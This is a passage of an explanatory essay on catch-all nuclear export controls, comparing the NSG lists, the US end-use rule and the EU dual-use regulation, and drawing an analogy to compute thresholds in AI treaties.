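# Catch-all nuclear export controls and the case for a similar clause in an AI treaty

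## How nuclear export lists work and what they leave out

Under export licensing, a company needs its government's permission to send certain goods abroad. The company tells a licensing authority what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and the authority grants or refuses a licence. Most trade doesn't need a licence. Governments require one for a limited set of products, which they name in control lists, and nuclear goods have their own lists.

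Dual-use goods are hard to control because they have ordinary industrial uses but can also help to make a nuclear weapon. Factories all over the world buy dual-use goods such as strong steel, accurate lathes, vacuum pumps and electronic motor drives. No government could investigate every sale, so the lists cover only some products of each kind, usually those that meet a technical threshold. A catch-all control requires a licence for goods on no control list if their end use (what the recipient intends to do with them) is prohibited, whatever their technical specifications.

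### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its two lists

The most important lists come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of 48 supplier governments. It grew out of meetings that seven of them held in London in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be used to build one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, published the group's official history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). According to that history, the NSG adopts its guidelines by consensus, and they are not legally binding. Each government writes them into its own legislation and decides its own licence applications. In the United States, the Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles nuclear equipment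 and material, and the Energy Department handles nuclear technology and assistance, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

The trigger list, from 1978, is the older of the two lists. It covers nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. A sale of anything on it triggers a demand that the receiving country accept IAEA safeguards, which are the agency's inspections and accounting. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) also require the recipient's government to give a formal assurance ruling out any use in a nuclear explosive device.

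The dual-use list followed in 1992. Its entries range from industrial equipment and materials to components for nuclear explosive devices. Most are defined by control parameters, the technical figures at which a product becomes a listed item. The dual-use list is meant to be definitive, unlike the trigger list, which is illustrative, so officials have to judge whether an item fits its description.

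Frequency changers show how the two lists divide products between them. A frequency changer supplies electric current at a chosen frequency and so sets the speed of a motor. Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate its isotopes, need frequency changers, and so do many ordinary machines. A frequency changer designed for centrifuges belongs on the trigger list. An ordinary one belongs on the dual-use list only if it meets all three thresholds in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023): multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, a frequency of at least 600 hertz, and frequency control better than 0.2 per cent.

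### A steel just short of its figure

One of the simplest entries covers maraging steel, a very strong alloy, if it is capable of "an ultimate tensile strength of 1950 MPa or more" at 20 °C. Tensile strength is the pull a material can bear before it breaks, measured here in megapascals (MPa). A maraging steel that reaches only 1900 MPa is not on the list.

Some centrifuge rotors are steel tubes that spin so fast that the load on their own walls can tear them apart. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube grows with the square of the wall's speed, so a tube of the weaker, unlisted steel would break at a speed about 1.3 per cent lower than that of an otherwise identical tube of the listed steel. An engineer with a free choice would use the listed steel, but one who cannot get it without a licence loses very little by using the weaker one.

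*Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (Rietz, 2002) reports that suspicious destination countries often tried to obtain a different product from the listed one and then converted it, at great expense, to the purpose they had in mind. Rietz was a lawyer who had defended German executives in export cases, including one who had supplied steel rotors for centrifuges.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also recognizes that equipment just short of its thresholds can matter. Its list covers lathes with a positioning accuracy better than 6 micrometres, except those limited to very small work. If an unlisted lathe is accurate to 8 micrometres or better, the group wants its builder to reaffirm the figure every eighteen months.

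The figures in the lists also change. The IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States* (1996) reproduces the 1996 text of the guidelines, in which the entry for rotor-forming mandrels (the tools over which a machine shapes a rotor tube) had an upper limit of 400 millimetres for the rotor's inside diameter. By 2023 the limit was 650 millimetres. The entry therefore didn't cover a mandrel for a 500-millimetre rotor in 1996, but the suppliers later decided that it should. Exceeding the limit was never good evidence that a mandrel was harmless, though the change doesn't prove that anyone exploited the gap.

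Software makes the threshold even harder to enforce. A manufacturer can build a frequency changer whose hardware runs well above 600 hertz, then use software to cap it below that figure. The current list therefore covers software and keys that release the extra performance, and under it governments should consider both hardware and software limits when they classify a frequency changer. These controls apply to a company that exports the key, but they don't obviously apply to a buyer who imports the capped device and works out how to remove the cap in their own country.

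### Why suppliers keep the figures

Suppliers still have good reasons to define listed goods by numerical thresholds. The first is that an exporter can tell whether the list covers its product before it signs a contract. A steelmaker needs a test certificate, but it does not need to know what its customer is planning, which it may be unable to find out. A customs laboratory that doubts the certificate can measure the steel's strength by pulling a sample until it breaks.

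For machine tools, the guidelines even specify the test procedure, which is to measure each axis of five machines of the same model by an international standard and use the average. Officials in Tokyo and Madrid who follow it should get much the same answer. This consistency matters because firms in the supplier countries compete. If one government judged a lathe by its accuracy and another by a hunch about the buyer, the stricter country's manufacturers would lose orders without any gain in safety. In a presentation at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) listed among its goals a common, non-discriminatory standard, as much legitimate trade as possible and a lighter licensing burden. According to the official history, entries are drafted narrowly to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable".

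The volume of trade is the other reason. Nilsson (2000), a US Commerce Department official, reported in *"Catch All" Controls* that more than 95 per cent of US exports were goods that fell under the export regulations but appeared on no control list. The department had processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 but fewer than 13,000 in the year before Nilsson spoke, because the government had lifted licensing requirements on so many goods as the Cold War ended. Lower thresholds on the lists would make much of that ordinary trade subject to licensing again.

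Lowering the thresholds would not solve the problem either. If the suppliers lowered the threshold for maraging steel to 1,900 megapascals, a steel of 1,850 would be unlisted, though only slightly weaker and still usable. Each reduction would subject more harmless customers to controls and still leave goods just below the new threshold unlisted.

The figures on the list also go out of date, and regular revision helps with this. The NSG publishes changes after its plenary meeting each year and sends a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years, most recently in April 2026. One change from 2025 adjusted the temperature range for turboexpanders, machines used in heavy-water production, to match their actual operating temperatures. Because revisions lag behind practice, anyone who reads the list can take advantage of outdated figures until they are corrected.

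### From Iraq's purchases to the Göteborg clause

The first American catch-all controls predate the Iraq case, where accounts of such controls usually begin. By Nilsson's account, US officials recognised from the 1970s onwards that other countries could use common goods, which normally needed no licence, to make weapons of mass destruction. In the early 1980s the United States introduced catch-all controls for items intended for nuclear end uses, and for some time the controls covered only those uses.

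Iraq then used unlisted goods to get around the export lists. The NSG's history, as circulated by the IAEA, does not name the country, but the description fits. It describes a party to the NPT that had pursued a secret weapons programme by acquiring dual-use items the guidelines did not cover and using them to build trigger-list equipment. A control list cannot block this route, because the buyer makes the listed equipment at home and imports only unlisted goods.

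Nilsson writes that US officials also found, before and during the Gulf War, that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The White House (1990) announced its response, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, on 13 December 1990, and scheduled it to take effect by 16 February 1991. The initiative required licences for exports that might be related to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons, put worldwide controls on 50 chemicals, and set penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped such weapons programmes. Items that might be used for nuclear weapons already needed licences, according to the statement. So the initiative is best read as an extension of the nuclear rule to other weapons, although Americans came to use its name for catch-all controls in general.

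Germany bore more responsibility, since German companies had supplied much of what Iraq bought. Rietz dates the two main rounds of tightening to 1990 and 1992, after inspectors from the United Nations and the IAEA had uncovered the deliveries. Between the two rounds, on 7 February 1991, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a set of cabinet measures. They raised the minimum sentence for serious breaches of the UN embargo on Iraq from six months to a year and allowed the state to confiscate the profits of illegal exports. The confiscation rule was clearly aimed at cases like that of an executive who had gone to prison for his part in providing Libya with a poison-gas plant and would reportedly come out several million dollars richer. The federal government told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that it regretted the misuse of German exports and had reformed its entire export control system.

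That reform involved both more staff and legal changes. The German licensing office had once handled about 100,000 applications a year with around 85 employees. By 2002, Rietz reports, it had four times the staff and a quarter of the applications. Rietz describes the catch-all clause as relatively new in German practice and gives as an example Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (cited here in its 2007 text). Article 4 required a licence for any product if the exporter knew of an actual or intended use in weapons production. The regulation's annex included the lists of the NSG and the other supplier groups, so by 2000 EU exporters had control parameters and a catch-all rule in the same law.

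The NSG moved more slowly. Its first response to Iraq, at a plenary meeting in Warsaw in 1992, was to add a list of dual-use goods, with some 65 items according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. The new list closed many of the gaps that Iraq had used, but it relied on technical thresholds and did not cover goods that fell below them. The members also agreed to tell one another when they refused a licence for a listed item.

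The guidelines then had no catch-all clause for more than a decade. The 1996 text has none, and neither does the May 2003 version in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2003), even though the members had just revised it to deal with nuclear terrorism. Both texts left each supplier free to apply the guidelines to unlisted "other items of significance", but neither called for this.

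That changed at the 2004 plenary in Göteborg, Sweden, a few months after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology. Since then, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's FAQ, members should ensure that their national law requires an authorisation for unlisted items that are or may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity. The American nuclear rule was about twenty years old by 2004. That same year, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliged all states to set up domestic controls against proliferation, including controls on end users.

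### The same kind of line in AI rules

Rules for artificial intelligence have begun to use a numerical threshold too, called a compute trigger, which is the amount of training compute above which a law or treaty applies. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, using a large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training text, so a small model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A compute trigger has the same appeal as the steel figure, because a developer can calculate the number before training starts and an inspector can compare it with the chips the developer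 had and the hours they ran. It also has the same weakness, because a model trained with one per cent less compute than the trigger falls outside the rule but may be able to do everything that a model just above it can. Computing thresholds also become outdated quickly. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, noted that by the autumn of 1993 even the Defense Department, which had earlier been more reluctant to approve some exports, agreed with the Commerce Department that the performance thresholds for controlled computers were unrealistically low. A compute trigger could likewise come to cover too much, or it could cover too little if developers learn to get more out of each operation.

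## What the catch-all clauses cover

Maraging steel with a strength of 1,900 megapascals is not on the dual-use list, but its seller may still need a licence, depending on what the buyer wants it for and whose law applies. The main versions of this rule are paragraph 5 of the NSG's dual-use guidelines (the clause from Göteborg), the American rule on nuclear end uses, and Article 4(1) of the EU's current dual-use regulation. All three cover goods bound for a workshop that builds nuclear bombs. They differ over goods for the plants that make the bomb's uranium or plutonium. This difference matters because Iraq used its unlisted imports to build equipment for such plants.

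### Paragraph 5, phrase by phrase

Under paragraph 5 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's July 2023 text, suppliers "should ensure" that their national law requires authorisation to transfer certain unlisted items. This applies if the items "are or may be intended", wholly or partly, for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity.

"Should ensure" applies to governments. The guidelines are not binding, so a government that never passed such a law would break only a political commitment. A second sentence weakens the commitment further by having suppliers implement the requirement "in accordance with their domestic licensing practices".

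The paragraph also calls for a licence requirement, which is weaker than a ban. The guidelines' basic principle describes which transfers of listed goods governments should refuse, but paragraph 5 has no equivalent for unlisted goods. An official reviewing an application for an unlisted pump can use the guidelines' general factors, such as whether the pump suits the stated end use and whether that end use suits the buyer. Any sensible official would refuse a pump meant for making a bomb, but that refusal would rest on the government's own judgement.

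The words "not listed in the Annex" cover everything outside the dual-use list. The clause sets no minimum value or technical specification and does not list suspicious products, so it can apply to a frequency changer with a maximum output of 590 hertz or to ordinary bolts. The official history published by the IAEA says the clause covers "nuclear-related items", but the operative text contains no such limit.

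The word "are" covers a buyer with a settled plan, and "may be" extends the clause to a buyer whose plan nobody can establish. The guidelines attach no probability to "may be", so read literally it would cover nearly any pump sold to any physics department, since someone there might conceivably work on a weapon. Governments can't run a licensing system that broadly, so they narrow the phrase in national law by tying the duty to what the exporter knows or suspects, or to a government notice. The guidelines also don't specify whose intention counts. Presumably it is the end user's, because the exporter usually intends only to make a sale.

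The words "in their entirety or in part" extend the clause to mixed orders. If a university orders twenty pumps and plans to pass one to a weapons laboratory, the order needs a licence even though the other nineteen are for teaching. Without these words, a buyer could hide a small weapons purchase inside a large legitimate one.

"In connection with" is broader than "in". A pump that evacuates a furnace in which engineers cast trial components is used in connection with the manufacture of a device, even if the pump never becomes part of a bomb or comes near uranium. A pump for the same laboratory's electron microscope probably qualifies too. It is less clear whether the air conditioning in the corridor does, and the guidelines contain no definition that would settle the question.

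### The missing fuel cycle

The last phrase, "nuclear explosive activity", limits the clause most. The guidelines define it as research on, or development, design, manufacture, construction, testing or maintenance of, a nuclear explosive device or its components or subsystems. A government can therefore require a licence while the device is still a research project. But the definition doesn't mention making the enriched uranium or plutonium, which is usually the hardest part of a weapons programme.

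The guidelines use a separate term, "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity", for that work when it escapes inspection. The term covers reactors and plants for conversion, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and isotope separation, among others, where the operator has no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards or doesn't meet it. Under the basic principle for listed goods, suppliers should not authorise transfers of a listed item for use in this activity or in nuclear explosive activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state, or where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to either activity or to nuclear terrorism. Paragraph 5 mentions only nuclear explosive activity.

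This omission can matter when the two lists don't match. In a review that ended in 2013, the NSG raised the maximum diameter for gas centrifuges on the trigger list from 400 to 650 millimetres. Composite tubes, which can serve as centrifuge rotors, have their own entry on the dual-use list, and the NSG's explanation of its amendments indicates that it updated this entry to match only about a decade later. In the meantime, an ordinary composite tube 500 millimetres in diameter was on neither list, and paragraph 5 didn't clearly cover its sale to an unsafeguarded enrichment plant.

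One could reasonably reply that if the plant's uranium is meant for a bomb, the tube indirectly serves the bomb's manufacture, and "in connection with" is broad enough to include it. The official history supports this reading, because it describes the clause as covering goods for a "nuclear weapons programme". But a government that relies on this reading needs some reason to link the plant with a weapon, whereas for listed goods the absence of safeguards is enough. A state with a secret programme will describe its enrichment plant as civil, so a supplier will struggle to show that link. The guidelines do let each supplier adopt a broader clause of its own.

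Paragraph 5 is wider than the basic principle in having no geographical limit, since the principle's outright rule against supplying listed goods for weapons work applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. Read literally, paragraph 5 would have Germany require a licence for an unlisted pump bound for Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

The paragraph ends by encouraging suppliers to share information on "catch-all" denials. For listed goods, the members agreed in 1992 on a stronger rule, under which a government should consult any member that has refused a transfer before approving it. A buyer who is refused an unlisted pump in one country therefore has a better chance of getting it in the next than a buyer who is refused a listed one.

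Later revisions seem to have left this wording unchanged. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes its July 2025 update of the dual-use guidelines as an update of the control list. The amendments it has explained are technical, such as a narrower entry for the platinum-coated catalysts used to recover tritium and produce heavy water. The consolidated text of April 2026 incorporates the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In a presentation the following month, the Group still cited paragraph 5 for the catch-all controls.

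### The American and European rules

The American rule fills the gap in paragraph 5. *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a licence for any item under the Commerce Department's export regulations if the exporter knows that someone will use it "directly or indirectly" in certain activities. These include nuclear explosive activities, which the rule defines in almost the same words as the NSG, and work on unsafeguarded reactors, fuel and conversion plants, and storage installations, even if they contain no nuclear material at the time of export.

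The rule also goes further than the NSG does even for listed goods. It covers plants that separate isotopes, reprocess used fuel, produce heavy water or make fuel containing plutonium, whether or not the IAEA inspects them. This is probably because such plants can bring a state close to weapons material while it still complies with its obligations. Inspectors may detect a diversion, but the government can expel them and keep the plant.

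This approach also makes the exporter's job easier, because finding out that a customer enriches uranium is simpler than finding out why. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to choose between naming a forbidden purpose and naming the kinds of work that could serve it.

The American rule also applies abroad, to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country. *EAR Part 744*, a set of slides by Tongele, Johnson and other Commerce Department officials, explains that catch-all controls can apply to American-made goods already overseas and to foreign products with more than a minimal share of controlled American content. A companion rule forbids Americans to support nuclear explosive activities in most countries, so an American broker could break the law by arranging the sale of a Korean pump that had never entered the United States.

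The slides also list what generally falls outside the nuclear rule, including uranium mining and milling, fusion reactors and most trade with safeguarded facilities. The rule exempts 22 destinations: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Turkey and 17 countries in western and northern Europe. Britain and France are among them, so under this rule an American company needs no licence to send unlisted goods to their weapons programmes. Poland, South Korea and Switzerland are not exempt, although the United States exempts all three from one of its controls on plants for chemical-weapon ingredients.

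The EU clause covers more types of weapons but is narrower on nuclear plants. Article 4(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies to unlisted items that are or may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or missiles that can deliver such weapons. The covered activities range from developing and producing these weapons to storing and detecting them. The article doesn't mention enrichment, reactors or safeguards.

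The clause covers only "dual-use items", but the regulation defines these to include anything with a non-explosive use that can assist "in any way" in making a nuclear weapon, so very little is excluded. An exporter comes under Article 4(1) once its authority has informed it of the suspected use. Member states may add other conditions that trigger the licence requirement. The Czech Republic, for example, also requires a licence when the exporter itself has grounds for suspicion, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Under the regulation, the EU's procedure for examining other members' refusals also covers unlisted goods, so a refused buyer should find it harder to get the goods from another country inside the EU than among NSG members generally.

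| | American nuclear rule | EU Article 4(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Any item under the export regulations, including many already abroad | Unlisted dual-use items leaving the EU |
| Work on a nuclear explosive device | Covered | Covered |
| Nuclear plants without safeguards | Covered | Covered only if the use is connected with a weapon |
| Nuclear plants under safeguards | Covered for isotope separation, reprocessing, heavy water and plutonium fuel | Covered only if the use is connected with a weapon |
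| Other weapons | Separate rules | Chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some military uses |
| Exempt destinations | 22 countries | None |

### One pump, three destinations

Suppose a manufacturer wants to export a vacuum pump that falls short of the dual-use list's specifications and was not designed for a nuclear plant. The manufacturer and its government both know where the pump is going, and the government has told the manufacturer of any weapons use it suspects. The destination is a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the EU and is not one of the 22 exempt countries. Since these assumptions settle who knows what, whether each clause covers the pump depends only on the clause's scope.

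All three texts require a licence if the pump is for weapons research at a weapons laboratory, even if the pump is ordinary and the laboratory is years from a working device. The case is less clear if the laboratory also treats cancer patients and wants the pump for its hospital equipment. The American rule depends on the activity the pump will be used for, so it doesn't cover a sale that really is for the hospital. The phrase "may be intended" in the other two texts is broader and could cover that sale, because the laboratory could easily move the pump to its weapons research.

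The texts differ when the buyer is an unsafeguarded enrichment plant. The American rule requires a licence because the plant separates isotopes, whatever the plant's purpose. Paragraph 5 and Article 4(1) apply only if the pump is or may be intended for use in connection with a weapon. A cautious official in Berlin could probably find that it may be, because the plant's owner has kept inspectors out. A less cautious official in another capital could accept the owner's claim to be running a civil fuel programme, and both texts would allow that.

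By contrast, none of the texts requires a licence to export the pump to a safeguarded power reactor, unless there is some sign that the buyer will divert it. The American rule covers some types of plant regardless of inspection, but it covers reactors only where safeguards are missing or the operator doesn't comply with them.

If the customer were a safeguarded enrichment plant instead, the pump would again need an American licence but would not need a European one without a sign of weapons use. Brazil and Germany both have such plants, but Germany is exempt from the American rule, so an American company needs a licence under this rule only for the Brazilian plant.

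A pump that needs a licence may still be approved for export. According to the eCFR, American officials weigh factors including the item's significance for nuclear purposes, the buyer's record of clandestine procurement and intelligence on the importing country's nuclear intentions. A common pump for a well-inspected plant could pass that review.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

A buyer can turn to suppliers outside the NSG, but Resolution 1540 binds every state. It requires effective domestic controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including appropriate controls over related materials, equipment and technology.

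The resolution does not require a catch-all clause. Nor does it oblige states to join the NSG, follow its guidelines or adopt its control parameters. Its definition of related materials refers to goods that treaties, supplier arrangements or national lists already cover, so a state that licenses only listed goods can plausibly claim to comply. The resolution also leaves each state to judge what is appropriate, though there is a fair policy argument that list-only controls are not "effective", since Iraq got around them.

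States outside the NSG can also declare that they will follow its guidelines, which would include paragraph 5. Nobody in the group checks these declarations, according to the official history. A government may still refuse a sale because the recipient state's controls are too weak to prevent the goods from being passed on, and both the NSG guidelines and the American rule refer to Resolution 1540 in their licensing factors.

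### Named buyers and embargoes

American officials use "catch-all" for controls on particular buyers and controls on particular uses, both of which can apply to unlisted goods. The best-known list of buyers is the Entity List. It names people, organisations and addresses that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to its national security or foreign policy interests. A committee from several departments decides who goes on the list. Each entry sets out which goods need a licence, and the requirement applies whenever a listed party takes part in the transaction.

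If the weapons laboratory were on the Entity List with a requirement for all goods, its hospital pump would need a licence too. The exporter would only have to look up the laboratory's name, not work out what it wanted. Like a control parameter, the list is easy to check but can be evaded, in this case by a buyer setting up a new company that isn't on it yet. Tongele and colleagues warn that a related list of military buyers, which has 57 entries, all in China, is not exhaustive and that exporters should still make their own checks.

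A buyer can also face restrictions without being found to have done anything wrong. The Commerce Department puts a foreign company on its Unverified List when it can't complete a check on how the company uses American goods, for instance because it can't find the company. Exporters can't then use licence exceptions for that buyer, and before sending it goods that need no licence, they must get the buyer to state the end use and promise to cooperate with checks.

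Embargoes depend on the destination. Security Council resolutions prohibit the supply of all NSG-controlled items to North Korea, as NSG members noted at their 2019 plenary, so a listed lathe may not go even to a genuine bicycle factory there. A catch-all control would not affect a sale to a genuine bicycle factory, and where it does apply, the government can still grant a licence.

Some rules combine the two. Article 4(1) of the EU regulation also covers unlisted goods for a military end use, but only if the purchasing or destination country is under an arms embargo. If such a country orders an unlisted pump for a tank factory, the authority can require a licence by informing the exporter. The clause doesn't cover the same pump if it is for a dairy in that country or for a tank factory in a country without an embargo.

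## What an exporter must know, ask and report

The vacuum pump examples assumed that the manufacturer knew where the pump was going. In practice, a manufacturer usually has an email from the buyer, a delivery address and perhaps a sentence about what the pump is for. Lawmakers have to decide how much doubt about the stated use should oblige the manufacturer to act, and what it must then do.

Any of four conditions can bring an unlisted export under control. The exporter may know of a prohibited end use, be aware of a high probability of one, or have grounds for suspecting one, which takes less evidence. The government may also notify the exporter that a particular unlisted export needs a licence. The American nuclear rule uses knowledge, high probability and notice. The EU uses awareness and notice, and lets its member states add suspicion.

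### Knowledge and high probability

The American rule applies when exporters "know" that someone will use their goods in one of the nuclear activities it names. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "know" more broadly than most people would. The definition includes positive knowledge that something is true or substantially certain to happen, as when an order form names a bomb workshop as the user. It also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, so an exporter who strongly believes that a pump is for a bomb workshop legally knows it, even without proof.

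Under the broader definition, officials can infer awareness from evidence that an exporter consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, says the definition targets "willful blindness". It traces the wording to the American law against bribing foreign officials, which has contained it since 1988 and applies it to companies that pay bribes through agents. The export regulations have contained it since 1996.

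The definition gives no figure for a high probability. In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not", meaning above 50 per cent. It argued that this would change nothing in practice, because companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable. It also proposed judging an exporter's knowledge by what a reasonable person in the same situation would conclude.

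Exporters disagreed. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2006), which withdrew the plan, reported 18 comments, nine of them from associations with many members. The most common objection was that the plan made real changes rather than clarifications. The commenters had a good case, because few people would call a 51 per cent chance a high probability, and under a reasonable-person test a careless exporter could "know" something it had never thought of. The definition in force still depends on what the exporter itself was aware of, though officials may infer this from the circumstances.

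The line is not perfectly clear, because the definition treats "reason to know" as another way of saying "know". Officials may also soon rely more on this definition. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) reported that a trade lawyer and an industry consultant expected this after an enforcement action against a semiconductor firm.

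According to the eCFR, the test applies to what the exporter knows at the time of export, re-export or transfer. A manufacturer that signs a contract in good faith in March and learns in May that the customer builds bombs can't ship in June without a licence, whatever the contract's terms.

### What an aware exporter must do

In the United States, an exporter that knows an item is meant for a prohibited use must get a licence before shipping it, even if no official has ever heard of the customer.

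Under Article 4(2) of the European Union's dual-use regulation, an exporter that is aware that unlisted goods are intended for a prohibited use must notify its national authority, which decides whether the export needs a licence. If the authority decides that it doesn't, the exporter may ship the goods without one. By contrast, an American exporter that knows of a prohibited use must get a licence or drop the sale.

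The American arrangement has the advantage that the exporter knows at once what the law requires. Article 4(2) sets no deadline for the authority's decision and doesn't expressly require the exporter to hold the goods until it is made, although shipping them earlier would defeat the purpose of notifying.

The exporter's duty to notify under Article 4(2) is also narrower than the authority's power to require a licence. An authority can require a licence by notice for goods that "are or may be intended" for a prohibited use, but an exporter has to notify the authority only about goods that "are intended" for such a use. A pump maker that knows only that its customer might pass the pump to a weapons laboratory is not clearly obliged to tell anyone.

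### Suspicion

Article 4(3) allows member states to fill this gap by requiring a licence if the exporter has grounds for suspecting that the goods are or may be intended for a prohibited use. This is a low threshold, since grounds for suspecting a possibility are enough. The regulation doesn't define "grounds", but the word suggests that evidence counts even if nobody at the company drew the obvious conclusion from it. A suspicion standard may therefore cover the careless exporter whom the American definition leaves out.

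Member states have split over whether to use this power. According to the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), published on 8 May, fifteen have adopted the suspicion standard: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. In Belgium, it applies in Flanders and Wallonia but not in the Brussels region. The other eleven have not adopted it: Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain.

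Most of the fifteen national provisions use nearly the same words as Article 4(3). Bulgaria's, as given in the note, only refers back to the regulation's conditions and doesn't spell out a suspicion test. Ireland's, one of the newer ones, took effect in August 2024.

Because of this split, an Austrian pump maker needs a licence if it has grounds for suspecting that its customer works for a weapons programme. A German competitor with the same grounds for suspicion has no duty under Article 4 until it becomes aware of the use or the German authority contacts it. Germany, France and the Netherlands are large exporters of industrial equipment, so much of Europe's relevant trade falls outside the suspicion standard.

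Information-sharing reduces the problem a little. A member state that requires a licence under Article 4 must immediately tell its customs service. It must also give the other members relevant details of the goods and the end user, unless it considers the matter too sensitive. The Austrian authority could warn the German one, which could then notify the firm in Munich. This works only if the firm in Salzburg reported its customer and the warning arrives before the pump leaves.

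Britain also restricts exports on suspicion of use in weapons of mass destruction (WMD), but it lets exporters clear a sale themselves. Article 6 of its Export Control Order 2008, *WMD purposes end-use control supplementing the dual-use Regulation*, applies to anyone with grounds for suspecting that unlisted goods are or may be intended for such weapons. They may not export the goods unless, "having made all reasonable enquiries", they are satisfied that the goods will not be used that way. The official guidance, *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* (2022), is more cautious. It tells exporters who suspect such a use that they must notify the government's Export Control Joint Unit, apply for a licence and wait for its assessment. A company that followed only the order might therefore ship goods without the official assessment that the guidance calls for.

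Japan makes suspicious buyers easier to identify by publishing their names. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has issued an End User List since it introduced its catch-all control in April 2002. METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025) added 87 entities, bringing the total to 835 in 15 countries and regions. The ministry stresses that this is not an embargo list, but an exporter must apply for a licence if the user of the goods is on it, unless it is evident that the goods will not serve weapons development. For listed buyers, Japan thus requires a licence by default, while an American exporter needs one when it has evidence of a bad use.

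### Notice from the government

Under the American nuclear rule, BIS may notify an exporter that it needs a licence for a specific export, or for specified goods going to a certain end user, even if the exporter suspects nothing. BIS can do this when there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the goods in, or divert them to, the nuclear activities the rule covers. A risk can be unacceptable without being probable, so BIS can act on weaker evidence than the exporter would need to "know" of such a use.

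BIS can notify everyone by amending the regulations, or it can notify a single company. Tongele and colleagues call the individual notice an "is informed" letter and count the Entity List as public notice. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give individual notice, presumably so that a junior official can't block a sale with an offhand comment.

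An official may give the notice orally, which is useful if the goods are already at the airport. Written notice, signed by the Deputy Assistant Secretary, must follow within two working days. If the call comes on a Friday morning, the letter is due by Tuesday. The call counts as notice, so the exporter should stop the shipment on Friday. The letter provides a record in case the parties later dispute in court whether the company received the notice.

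The rule doesn't oblige BIS to set out its evidence. That lets officials use intelligence they can't disclose, but a company can lose a customer without ever learning why. The paragraph on notices doesn't repeat the exemption for 22 countries, so BIS could apparently require a licence for a pump going to Germany if it saw an unacceptable risk that someone there would divert it.

The rule expressly requires a licence from exporters who know of a prohibited use, even if BIS has not notified them. Otherwise any exporter could say that nobody had told it to stop, and the control would cover only buyers the government had already found. The exporter is often the first to see a suspicious order, sometimes months before any official does.

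BIS also sends letters that warn companies without requiring a licence. In March 2024, for example, it began giving companies the names of foreign parties that, according to commercial data, had been diverting high-priority goods to Russia. A company that gets such a letter should check its dealings with those parties closely for warning signs, and will find it much harder to claim later that it was unaware.

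In the EU, a notice from the national authority likewise creates a licence requirement, but Article 4 doesn't specify who must sign it or whether it must be in writing. In Japan, an exporter must get a licence once METI notifies it, even if neither the end use nor the end user would otherwise have required one, according to the University of Fukui's *Security Export Control Handbook*. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) describes an extension of this power to exports bound for 27 countries, including the United States, Germany and South Korea. The ministry cites growing concern about military diversion.

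### One order from enquiry to shipment

Suppose an American company with forty employees makes a vacuum pump that isn't on any control list. A trading firm emails to order twelve for a plant that freeze-dries coffee. The firm's country is outside the EU and is not exempt from the American rule. The firm wants seals that resist fluorine gases, declines installation even though the price includes it, and gives a freight company's warehouse as the final destination.

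The manufacturer checks the pump against the control list and the names against the government's lists of restricted buyers, and finds no matches. It could have stopped there if the order had been ordinary. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its guidance on knowing one's customer, says exporters may rely on what a buyer tells them unless they see warning signs, which it calls "red flags". They have no general duty to check the buyer's story.

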